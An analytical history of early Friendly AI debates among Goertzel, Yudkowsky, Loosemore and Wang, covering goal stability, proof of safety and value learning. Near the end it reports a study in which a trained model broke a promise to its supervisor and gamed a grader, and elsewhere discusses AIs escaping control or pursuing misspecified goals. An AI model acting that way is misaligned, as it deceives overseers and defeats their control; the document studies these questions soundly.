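Ben Goertzel was reading Yudkowsky's work before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Around October 2000, Yudkowsky mentioned on a mailing list that Goertzel had read his earlier *Coding a Transhuman AI* and that the two had traded comments on Friendly AI on SL4. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade Goertzel to overdesign his system in case a takeoff came very quickly. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, wrote an endorsement that appeared at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He did not promise to build any of it, but within a year he was working out how much of it would fit into Novamente.

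### A goal node for Friendliness

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to explain Novamente's goal system. Goertzel (2002) replied on 8 March, in *Novamente goal system*, that this part of the design was hard to describe on its own. Instead he sent SL4 a rough draft about Friendly AI from a book he was writing on Novamente.

Novamente stored its knowledge as a network of nodes and links, and some nodes represented goals. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the supergoal behind everything the AI did. Novamente had no built-in goal hierarchy, but Goertzel thought he could get much the same effect by adjusting its settings. The programmers would constantly feed activation to a goal node called MaximizeFriendliness so that it strongly influenced what the system did. They would also encourage the system to link its other goals to this node as subgoals. In the greenhouse robot, "fill the tank" would come to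 count as one way of being Friendly.

A programmer could have started work because Goertzel had named a node and explained how to treat it. But he did not specify how the system would measure Friendliness, so a tester could have checked that the node was active without learning whether the system was Friendly.

Goertzel doubted that the arrangement would last. If the AI rewrote itself to stay Friendly, a small mistake could leave it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then rely on that worse judgement for the next rewrite. Yudkowsky expected an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification to make too few errors for this to matter, but Goertzel was not so sure. He also doubted that adding a second goal of never changing the concept of Friendliness would help much. Each concept in Novamente got its meaning from its relations to a huge number of others, so the Friendliness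 node could look the same after a rewrite even though its meaning had changed.

Some simple arithmetic shows what was at stake. Suppose that each rewrite adds one unit of error to the greenhouse robot's idea of a healthy crop. After 100 rewrites the error is 100. Now suppose that the robot also removes a tenth of the existing error each time:

new error = 0.9 × old error + 1

If the error starts at zero, it never exceeds 10, however often the robot rewrites itself. Yudkowsky relied on this kind of correction. Goertzel worried that the ability to correct errors might itself decay. As the fraction of the error removed falls towards zero, the limit on the error disappears.

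Goertzel suggested that an evolving Novamente might have to stay in constant contact with people. Humans who often talk to each other tend to keep the same concepts, so an AI living among Friendly humans might keep a human idea of Friendliness. This resembles Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, since both depend on people to correct the AI from outside. But Yudkowsky had specified how the AI should interpret what people told it, while Goertzel relied on a tendency he had observed in humans. He admitted that constant contact was not "a demonstrable panacea".

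### Can anyone predict whether a goal will last?

When the argument resumed in May, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, which people had believed was stable because of informal arguments until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

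Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because a Friendly AI, unlike a storm, would choose how to change. He thought anyone who saw self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that made it more than drift, and so could not build a Friendly AI. He also warned against assuming that intelligence alone would make an AI care about morality, since its designers would have to create whatever made it care.

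Neither argument is conclusive. Engineers routinely build complex nonlinear systems that stay stable, such as aircraft autopilots, so complexity alone does not show that stability is unpredictable. Yudkowsky, however, was describing an AI that already understood philosophy and wanted to remain Friendly. Such an AI might well correct its own drift, but Goertzel was asking how anyone could know beforehand that a real program would be like that.

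### Easy values and hard values

In his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, which was circulating by 6 May, Goertzel (2002) argued against giving Friendliness the top position. He believed that minds tend to organise themselves as a "dual network", a hierarchy overlaid with a web of associations, in which abstract concepts control more concrete ones. "Be good to humans" seemed to him too concrete for the top of the hierarchy and unnatural for a nonhuman mind, so he expected self-modification to overturn it. He rated the probability of this kind of failure as extremely high and thought Yudkowsky rated it as fairly low. He acknowledged that nobody had a theory good enough to calculate this probability and that the dual network was only a hypothesis.

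Goertzel then divided values into Easy and Hard, according to how easily a programmer could build them in. A program can measure the Easy values mathematically. Novamente had a PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the brain's pleasure signals. The node's satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them, or preserved old ones that had proved useful.

The Hard values concerned life and the happiness of others. A newly built AI would not know what happiness was, so a programmer could not instruct it to take pleasure in happy people. Once the AI had learned the concept, it would be spread across many nodes and links, and a programmer would struggle to find it and connect it to the PleasureNode. Goertzel therefore preferred to have teachers train the system by giving it pleasure when it was near living things or happy people.

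Training of this kind would work much better if the system could detect signs of life and emotion. Novamente could not do this in 2002, so it could get automatic pleasure from patterns but not from anybody's wellbeing. Goertzel was postponing the work on perception for at least a couple of years, and he saw the danger that a system might become superhuman at mathematics or astronomical data analysis without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy. This suggests a good requirement, that the system must recognise human happiness with a certain accuracy before its other abilities pass a certain level, but Goertzel did not specify either figure.

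One of Novamente's goals did come from experience with running software. Goertzel's team found that early prototypes needed a direct goal of staying healthy, so that they would immediately treat using up all available memory as bad. In theory, an AI could work out that it should look after itself because this would help it do good. Goertzel thought programmers might be able to remove the health goal later.

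Neither of these 2002 texts contains evidence that Novamente adopted Yudkowsky's improvements counter. This is a little surprising, because Goertzel considered a hard takeoff plausible and the counter did not depend on anyone's theory of goals. He may have thought the counter was premature.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that Goertzel had confused the order of categories, from abstract to concrete, with the order of goals, from ends to means. The two orders need not match. People's goals usually concern things they can picture and handle, such as chairs, which sit at a middle level of abstraction between furniture and kitchen stools. Yudkowsky thought that much of Friendliness was at this level too, and that even an abstract supergoal could be stable if the AI kept getting feedback about it, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

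This is a good answer to the objection based on the dual network. "Keep the plants alive" is more concrete than "create new patterns", but it could still be the greenhouse robot's supergoal. The answer is weaker against Goertzel's practical objection that programmers may not be able to find a learned concept inside the system.

By 2004 the two men also clearly wanted different things. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed a principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which meant maximising happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, much like the Easy values applied on a larger scale. He conceded that happiness and growth alone would probably not preserve humanity, since humans are far from maximally happy and "basically begging to be transcended". Adding choice would give people some protection,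 but it was only one of the quantities to weigh. If two beings' wishes conflicted, the principle favoured the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth, which might often be a superintelligence. Goertzel's objection to Friendliness was therefore partly about values, and a clearer specification could not have removed that part.

### The institute pays for an AGI project

Despite these disagreements, the Singularity Institute and Novamente provided seed money for Goertzel's next project, OpenCog, in 2008. Goertzel also took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He gave this account in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an October 2010 blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also put on its website.

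In August 2008 Goertzel (2008) announced a paper on whether a self-modifying system keeps its original goals. He said the paper offered new ways to formalise the question but no answer, and warned readers not to be fooled by the mathematical language into thinking he had proved anything.

The partnership weakened after Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser. He called this perfectly ordinary for a small organisation.

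In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt mentioned another difference, which was that the institute had come to prefer closed development. Goertzel and Pitt favoured publishing the code so that outsiders could find its flaws, and they distrusted elite groups who claimed to know what was best for everyone. They accepted that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. The disagreement over openness may have contributed to the separation, though Goertzel did not give it as a reason.

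### The "Scary Idea", premise by premise

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay because people influenced by the institute had filled his blog's comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One commenter compared going ahead without being completely sure it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the commenters' belief that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would very probably end the human race by accident.

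Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he rejected the claim that this was highly likely. He had not found a clear argument for that claim, so he put one together from four premises.

The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible but was not convinced, because he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.

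According to the second premise, human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose most or all respect for actual human values. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal and took many forms. That variety is not very reassuring, because the people who hold these values share the same biology. He had made this point himself in 2002, arguing that human cultures vary so widely that it would be "bizarre and foolish" not to expect an AGI's moral system to be very different from theirs.

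The third premise is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible and did not know how to estimate the odds. But he thought it very unlikely before some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

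The argument also requires the premise that a hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably produce an AGI that did not respect humans' right to exist. Goertzel had no strong sense of this probability. He expected it to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel knew that acting on the Scary Idea meant he would have to stop building AGI and stop publishing theories about how to build it. He refused because he did not accept its premises. He does not complain in any of these answers that the advice was too vague to follow.

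### The case against proof

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. His reasons correspond quite closely to the parts of Jackson's formula: the surroundings (E), the machine's specification (S) and the customer's requirement (R).

Goertzel objected to E on the grounds that a proof about a real computer depends on physics, and that people's understanding of physics sometimes changes radically. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who were waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating it. This part of his case is weak, because engineers always prove things relative to assumptions, and nobody rejects the safety case for a lift because some far-fetched event could violate them. Goertzel himself had suggested earlier in the essay that "provably" might mean relative to assumptions that responsible people considered reasonable.

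Goertzel's argument was stronger on R. Even if someone could prove that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue a goal, nobody knew how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough for the proof. People understand their values largely through habit, empathy and remembered experience, so Goertzel thought an AGI would learn them best by living with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. He called Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition a great science-fiction idea but "incredibly infeasible".

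Based on neuroscience and his own design work, Goertzel strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. Shane Legg had also questioned in 2006 whether Friendly AI was provable. But unpredictable behaviour does not by itself make a system's aims unprovable. For example, a programmer may be unable to predict a chess program's next move and still know that it selects moves to win the game.

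Goertzel's own design, GOLEM (the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), was meant to improve its intelligence radically while keeping its original goals. It was an outer structure that engineers could wrap around any of several kinds of AGI, with a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) gave "an informal but careful argument" that the design might succeed. He was aiming for a system that was probably beneficial and almost surely not destructive, which is weaker than a guarantee.

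Goertzel had already judged GOLEM impractical in 2010 because it would waste far too much computing power. Much of that power would presumably go into estimating what a changed version of the system would do before trusting it. OpenCog was much more efficient, but it had no comparable argument that its goals would last. Goertzel still thought GOLEM was closer to provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. He may have been right, but the impracticality of one design is not strong evidence that nobody can find a practical one.

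### Build early systems and study them

Goertzel proposed a programme of experiments in place of proof. Researchers would build early AGI systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters and robot butlers. They would study these systems' ethics and thinking, and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause development, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

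The programme depends heavily on Goertzel's answer to the third premise. If a system could take off before anyone recognised it as highly intelligent, the first experiments would already be dangerous. He did not explain how to measure an artificial toddler's ethics or what result would justify a pause. A pause also seems unrealistic on his own view, since he insisted in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

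Goertzel was more worried about malicious people using early AGI for massive destruction. He also thought people would die if AGI were delayed, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases. He wrote that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser discussed the essay with Goertzel in early 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled an online session of a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the institute told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be Friendly. He objected that nobody was planning to build a random mind. He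 wanted to give an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it carefully and integrate it into society. According to Goertzel, she retreated to saying that some risk remained and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel had already had much the same argument with several other people from the institute. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition. He said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

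Muehlhauser shared some of Goertzel's frustration. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments formally and write up those for whatever he still believed. Although he did not agree that the idea was false, admitting the lack of such an argument was a considerable concession, because the institute's supporters had been telling Goertzel that the institute had proved OpenCog would kill everyone.

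Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, drafted a more direct answer in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He accepted that Goertzel's complaint was valid and set out to show that even the carefully raised AGI Goertzel had described would very probably be unFriendly. He argued that an AGI will eventually escape human control, and that its understanding of what people want will then matter only if that understanding guides its actions. That requires someone to define people's intentions and the concepts those intentions depend on. Everyday concepts are so complicated that an AGI without human biases would probably learn slightly different ones. The AGI might exploit any difference, with disastrous results, and people could not inspect its concepts to find the difference in time.

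Goertzel had himself given evidence for the last step in 2002, when he explained how hard it would be to find the concept of human happiness inside Novamente. The weakest step is the claim that any small difference is likely to be catastrophic. People's concepts often differ slightly, and they usually cope with the differences, though no person is superintelligent. One reader complained that Sotala had merely numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion and had not defined AGI. Sotala called the draft informal too, and later said that the institute had kept him busy with other work.

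The dialogue also exposed a tension in Goertzel's views on goal drift. Muehlhauser asked whether a superintelligence with the goal of turning every molecule into a Mickey Mouse shape would ever give it up. Goertzel thought such a system was probably impossible, because real minds would not run entirely on explicit goals and so would tend to drift away from stupid ones. In 2002 he had worried that an AI would lose its Friendliness through drift, but now he was counting on drift to remove bad goals. The two views could be reconciled if drift tended to improve goals by human standards, but he admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. The closest he came was calling the Mickey Mouse goal "out of sync with the Cosmos".

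When they continued the discussion in April and May, Goertzel observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes how societies usually treat new technology, but it does not show that those who want to stop a project that might kill everyone should bear the burden of proof.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

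Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody could guarantee Friendliness but that developers could make it more likely. Their nine proposals for doing so vary widely in how useful they are to an engineer.

| Proposal | Kind | What a team could do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AGI acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge | Partial requirement | Connect ethical learning to six types of memory | A test of success |
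| Provide ethical teaching suited to its stage of development | Project policy | Have human players teach game characters | A way to tell when it has learned a lesson |
| Give it a stable, hierarchical goal system | Nearly a requirement | Build top goals and derive subgoals | Figures for stability and control |
| Keep early self-improvement slow, with people involved | Project policy | Give the AGI a motive to consult people | A speed limit |
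| Link it to the "Global Brain" of people and the internet | Partly policy, partly hope | Connect it to online information and many users | A reason to expect good values |
| Help people with opposing views reach a consensus | Hope | Develop better tools for discussion | A method that works worldwide |
| Create a mutually supportive community of AGIs | Hope | Help AGIs understand each other's thoughts | Several AGIs with similar ethics |
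| Advance software and ethical theory together | Policy for the whole field | Reconsider designs at each stage | Someone able to enforce a delay |
| Develop advanced AGI sooner | Policy for the whole field | Start serious work now | Evidence that this makes progress safer |

Goertzel had changed his mind about the goal system. In 2002 he had stressed that Novamente had no built-in goal hierarchy, but he and Pitt now recommended one or more top goals from which the system would derive its subgoals. They argued that human motivation was a poor model, since people often drop their goals and may abuse great power. The change brought OpenCog closer to Yudkowsky's advice, though the design still allowed "spontaneous" activity outside the explicit goals. Goertzel and Pitt asked only that the goals govern a "significant percentage" of what the system did. A team could turn this into a requirement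 by setting a figure, such as 80% of processing time, and measuring whether the system met it.

Their proposal for ethical knowledge also names real components. For example, OpenCog would use episodic memory, its record of past events, to judge a situation by comparing it with similar ones. A teacher would comment on its choices, and its goal system would lead it to seek the teacher's approval at first. A tester could measure how often the teacher approved, but this measure would have the same weakness as Hibbard's happiness recogniser, since a system can win approval without being ethical.

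Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGI to consult people and other AGIs while it improved itself, because they thought isolation would make it more likely to go astray. Yudkowsky had suggested almost the opposite, keeping an AI off the internet until it understood Friendliness adequately. Goertzel and Pitt did not specify what speed of self-improvement would be too fast, which is the kind of figure the improvements counter would have provided.

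Goertzel and Pitt also hoped to use the internet to find out what people value. They gave the example of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. Coherent Extrapolated Volition would leave out the desire to kill because Bob aspires to be nonviolent. Goertzel's earlier alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, would leave it out because few people share it and it does not fit a compact, consistent account of human values. By 2012 he and Pitt preferred to speak of "blended" volition, in which people with opposing views would work out a combination that kept enough of what mattered to each of them. Their model was the discussions that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa, where opponents explored possible futures together in detail. This approach left the difficult work to people instead of a superintelligent program, but they would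 have to finish it before it was time to set the first powerful AGI's goals.

The community of AGIs would correct any member that began to behave badly. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the community could not protect anyone from a member that went through a hard takeoff and left the others powerless.

They argued for developing AGI early because ethical theory would have more time to keep up. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so turning the same ideas into working systems would take longer in 2012 than in 2022. But starting early helps only if the project also finishes early. If it is still incomplete when much faster computers arrive, it may have given every other developer a head start. Goertzel estimated in January 2012 that his team had implemented "maybe 50%" of the OpenCog design.

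Goertzel and Pitt also did not expect governments to slow AGI development. They saw no reliable way to distinguish early AGI from ordinary AI software that businesses and armies would refuse to give up, and a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a definitive test. They also thought a ban might drive the work to countries that cared less about ethics. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a later essay on Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, reported that Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI and might even restrict its development to a small set of government-approved researchers, which was about as far from OpenCog's approach as possible.

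In 2012 the motivations of OpenCog's virtual characters came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory and included demands for energy, for the company of others, and for certainty, which encouraged exploration. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that these were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". They were mainly studying how the demands interacted and affected behaviour. They planned to have human players teach the characters ethics but had not yet done so, and they had not implemented Psynese, the mechanism meant to let one OpenCog system understand another's thoughts. Goertzel had called for experiments on the ethics of early AGI systems in 2010, and his own project had a suitable place to run them, but he had not yet begun any there.

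## Richard Loosemore's objection that the feared designs would not work

Goertzel thought a catastrophe was possible but saw no good argument that it was likely. Richard Loosemore went further, arguing that the AIs in the best-known warnings could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He understood the advice about Friendly AI but thought it concerned a kind of machine that nobody would ever get to work. Loosemore was a cognitive scientist at Wells College in Aurora, New York, and said in 2015 that he had been building AI systems for 25 years. In a 2012 chapter, he and Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion was probable.

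### Local rules and global behaviour

Loosemore was already arguing about motivation on SL4 in August 2005. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he described a mind with an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. The default motive was curiosity, without which the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

A year later he turned to complex systems, in which many simple parts adapt to one another. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. These rules produce "glider guns", patterns that keep sending out small moving shapes. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, doubted that any equation could turn the rules into a list of all such patterns. He thought AGI would be similar. Yudkowsky favoured Bayesian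 methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, but Loosemore thought a system built from Bayesian parts might not reason that way as a whole. Like Goertzel, he concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee Friendliness, though he allowed there might be "other indications" of it.

This is a good reason to run a system before trusting it, but it does not rule out every proof. Nobody can list all the patterns in the Game of Life, yet it is easy to prove that none of them spreads faster than one cell per step. A safety proof might only need to establish a limit of that kind. Loosemore said he had other ideas about how to build AGI, but refused to discuss them until people understood his criticism.

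### Goal statements and weak constraints

Loosemore described the alternative in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium at Stanford University in March 2014. He gave a longer version in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015).

Both versions contrast two designs. In what Loosemore called Canonical Logical AI, each basic symbol stands for something in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements that have some degree of truth. Goals are also statements, which a separate module breaks into subgoals. The module scores each possible state of the world by how desirable it is and looks for the plan with the highest expected score. Loosemore traced this module back to the planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and thought Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Omohundro all took it for granted.

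Loosemore called his own design Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its units need not stand for anything individually. Each one weakly influences many others, and they all keep adjusting until they are as consistent with one another as possible. One of his examples was an early model of word recognition. If a word begins with W, O, R and a smudge makes the last letter look like either K or R, the first three letters strengthen the unit for "WORK", which strengthens the unit for K. Since "WORR" is not a word, the unit for R gets no such boost, and the model settles on K without having any rule about smudges.

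Loosemore wanted motivation to work the same way, so that no single goal statement could ruin everything. If the greenhouse robot's only goal is to maximise the number of green plants, it may well replace its tomatoes with plastic ones. If it instead weighs 100 learned considerations worth one point each, with 20 in favour of the plan and 80 against, the plan scores −60. A fault that makes one of the 80 switch sides raises the score only to −58. The plan wins only if at least 31 of them switch. If each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the probability of this is less than one in a billion billion.

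The calculation depends heavily on the considerations being independent. If 40 of them came from one batch of photographs in which every healthy plant was green and every dead one brown, that flaw could make all 40 wrong at once, and the robot would order the plastic tomatoes. A reader raised the problem of correlated errors in 2015. Loosemore answered that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent, but he had no AGI in which to measure this.

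### The Maverick Nanny argument

The nanny in the title comes from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues against this story.

1. Engineers do their best to build a superintelligent AI that will make humans happy.
2. The AI concludes that the best plan is to put everyone on a dopamine drip, by force if necessary.
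3. The engineers protest that they meant nothing of the kind. The AI is intelligent enough to understand them.
4. It also knows that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often has to cut a search short for lack of time.
5. It goes ahead anyway, so it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
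6. The AI therefore holds that its reasoning can fail and also that its conclusions are always correct, which is a contradiction.
7. An AI that could ignore so large a contradiction would have ignored others throughout its development, and would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore added that an AI clever enough to notice the contradiction would recommend that it be redesigned as a swarm relaxation system, so even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a threat.

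The argument fails at step 5. People who know they are fallible still act on their conclusions, and an AI could do the same. It also might not consider the drip a mistake. The engineers' protest is excellent evidence of what they meant, but it counts against the plan only if the AI is trying to do what they meant.

Step 7 has a related weakness. An AI with the wrong goal still has good reason to correct its errors about physics or medicine, because they would interfere with that goal. It could therefore become very capable without ever correcting the goal itself.

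### Knowing and caring

The best reply to Loosemore, known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", answered an earlier version of his argument. In this reply, a superintelligence would indeed understand what people want, perhaps better than they do, but its programmers have to write its first goals while it is still a simple "seed" that cannot understand an instruction such as "do what we mean". They must translate the instruction into criteria that the seed can apply, and the superintelligence cannot help them because it does not exist yet. If they get the criteria slightly wrong, the grown AI will know it and pursue them anyway, because those criteria select its actions. It could rewrite itself to be Friendly, but it would do so only if its existing goals favoured the change.

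A reader of Loosemore's 2015 essay made the same point with an example. Suppose programmers write code that maximises B001, their attempt at defining benevolence, when they would prefer B002. The AI might work out that they would prefer B002, but the reader asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would then switch. Loosemore replied that this was the standard argument and that his paper had already answered it. It had not, because the machine in this example does not need to believe that it is infallible.

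The two sides assumed different ways of storing goals. In the genie reply, the part of the AI that selects its actions can stay as the programmers wrote it while the AI's knowledge grows, unless they deliberately connect the two. Loosemore assumed that motivation would use the same web of concepts as thought, so a system that understood happiness better would also pursue it better. He was right that designers could build an AI this way, and his argument is fair criticism of anyone who claims that every possible AI would behave like the nanny. His own account from 2005 supports his argument less well, because a mind whose motives lie in a system underneath its intelligence could easily know one thing and want another.

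Loosemore's main evidence for swarm relaxation was that the world's roughly seven billion people were already examples of it, while nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence. But people also illustrate the genie reply, that a system can understand what someone wants without caring about it. A confidence trickster understands what the victim wants and cheats them anyway. Biologists know that evolution shaped sexual desire because it led to children, but they still use contraception.

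An AI with Yudkowsky's external reference semantics would doubt its own supergoals, which is close to what Loosemore wanted. Yudkowsky thought programmers had to build in this doubt, whereas Loosemore expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to arrive at something like it. Loosemore told one reader that giving an AI empathy was an "elementary step". He evidently expected it to succeed, "assuming the designers knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it", but the Singularity Institute based its case on the claim that nobody had this knowledge.

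### What an engineer could have built

The most usable part of Loosemore's proposal was what he called checking code, which compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checking "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI would do this without first asking their permission. This is a good answer if the AI has to check every plan, including any plan to rewire someone's brain. In the greenhouse, an engineer could require the robot to wait for a programmer's approval before it uproots anything, and could test this in an afternoon.

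A general AI needs a rule for when to ask people for approval. It will never get anything done if it asks before moving its arm half a degree, but if it asks only when it expects an objection, the check depends on the very judgement it was meant to test. When readers pressed him on this, Loosemore said that the AI would use its background knowledge, and that a description of what counts as a significant action could fill a massive book. The rule therefore needed the swarm relaxation architecture, and he acknowledged in the 2015 essay that such AGI systems "have not been built yet", although parts such as neural networks had.

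Neither version of the paper includes a specification, an algorithm or code. In the LessWrong discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore conceded he had not given enough detail about swarm relaxation. He told another reader that there was nothing really good to read on the subject and that he ought to write something. Yudkowsky's improvements counter was crude, but it gave a programmer much more to work with.

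An engineer could still have used a small network to test whether the constraints were as independent as Loosemore believed. The engineer would disable one constraint at a time and count how many of 1,000 decisions changed, then repeat the count with all the constraints learned from the same data disabled at once. If many more decisions changed the second time, the constraints would be less independent than he believed. The engineer would also have to check whether the original decisions were correct, since a network can be very stable and still be wrong.

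In a paper for the 2006 AGI workshop, Loosemore urged AI researchers to find out by systematic experiment how local mechanisms produce global behaviour. Yet in 2015 he wrote that swarm relaxation systems would be "inherently stable", though he had none to observe. If nobody can derive a complex system's behaviour from its parts, nobody can derive its stability that way either, so he had good reason to want experiments on this claim too.

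### Whose wishes a trained model follows

Large language models can now be used to partly test whether understanding people's wishes leads a system to follow them. They are neural networks with no list of goal statements, so in this respect they are closer to Loosemore's design than to the one he attacked. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely.

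In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such models follow the grader or their developers when the two disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

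| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whatever the leadership preferred. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave similar results. These results are evidence against the assumption that a network will act on its makers' wishes once it has learned what they are. But they come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and nobody had designed o3's motivation as Loosemore proposed, so they are weaker evidence about the system he had in mind. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit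 tests, and it made the promise but did not keep it.

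## NARS and AERA: safety through education, testing and limits on growth

Pei Wang, like Loosemore, thought the best-known warnings described a kind of AI that nobody would build. But Wang had a running program, NARS, whose rules for deriving goals are public, so readers can check some of his claims. Kristinn Thórisson's group in Iceland adopted Wang's definition of intelligence for its own system, AERA. Both men expected people to make an AI safe mainly by raising it well, and Thórisson's group tried to work out how an AI must be designed for this to work.

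### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, the conditions NARS is designed to work under. The greenhouse robot, for example, must decide whether to water a bed before it has reviewed every fact it has learned about tomatoes. The definition excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Wang thought most of the Singularity Institute's conclusions applied only to such agents.

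NARS therefore has no permanent axioms. It attaches two numbers to each belief, and Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, a paper from Wang's university, gives the formulas. If the system has w pieces of evidence about a belief, and w⁺ of them support it, then:

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. Suppose the robot has seen 20 plants with green leaves, of which 19 were healthy. Its belief that a plant with green leaves is healthy has a frequency of 19/20, or 0.95, and a confidence of 20/21, also about 0.95. Confidence never reaches 1, however much evidence the system collects.

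### A goal that comes apart from its source

NARS derives goals by reasoning backwards. If it wants C and believes that A leads to C, it derives the goal A. Each goal also has a frequency and a confidence, which measure how far achieving it would contribute to what the system wants overall. Xu calculates them with the standard NARS formula for deduction, where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the belief and the original goal:

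f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Some earlier versions of NARS used a slightly different formula for goals.

The robot starts with the goal "keep the plants healthy", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. From its belief about green leaves, it derives the goal "make the leaves green", with a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.81. It has learned from ten trials on fallen leaves that paint turns leaves green, so it derives the goal "paint the leaves". Watering has restored eight of the ten plants the robot tried it on.

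| Derived goal | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Paint the leaves, at first | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Paint the leaves, after four painted plants have died | 0.79 | 0.51 |

At first, painting has more support than watering on both measures. The robot's goal is still healthy plants, and its belief about green leaves was accurate for every plant it had seen, but the belief fails once the robot starts painting leaves green. If the robot checks whether painted plants survive, it corrects the mistake after losing four plants, though a teacher could have corrected it with fewer losses.

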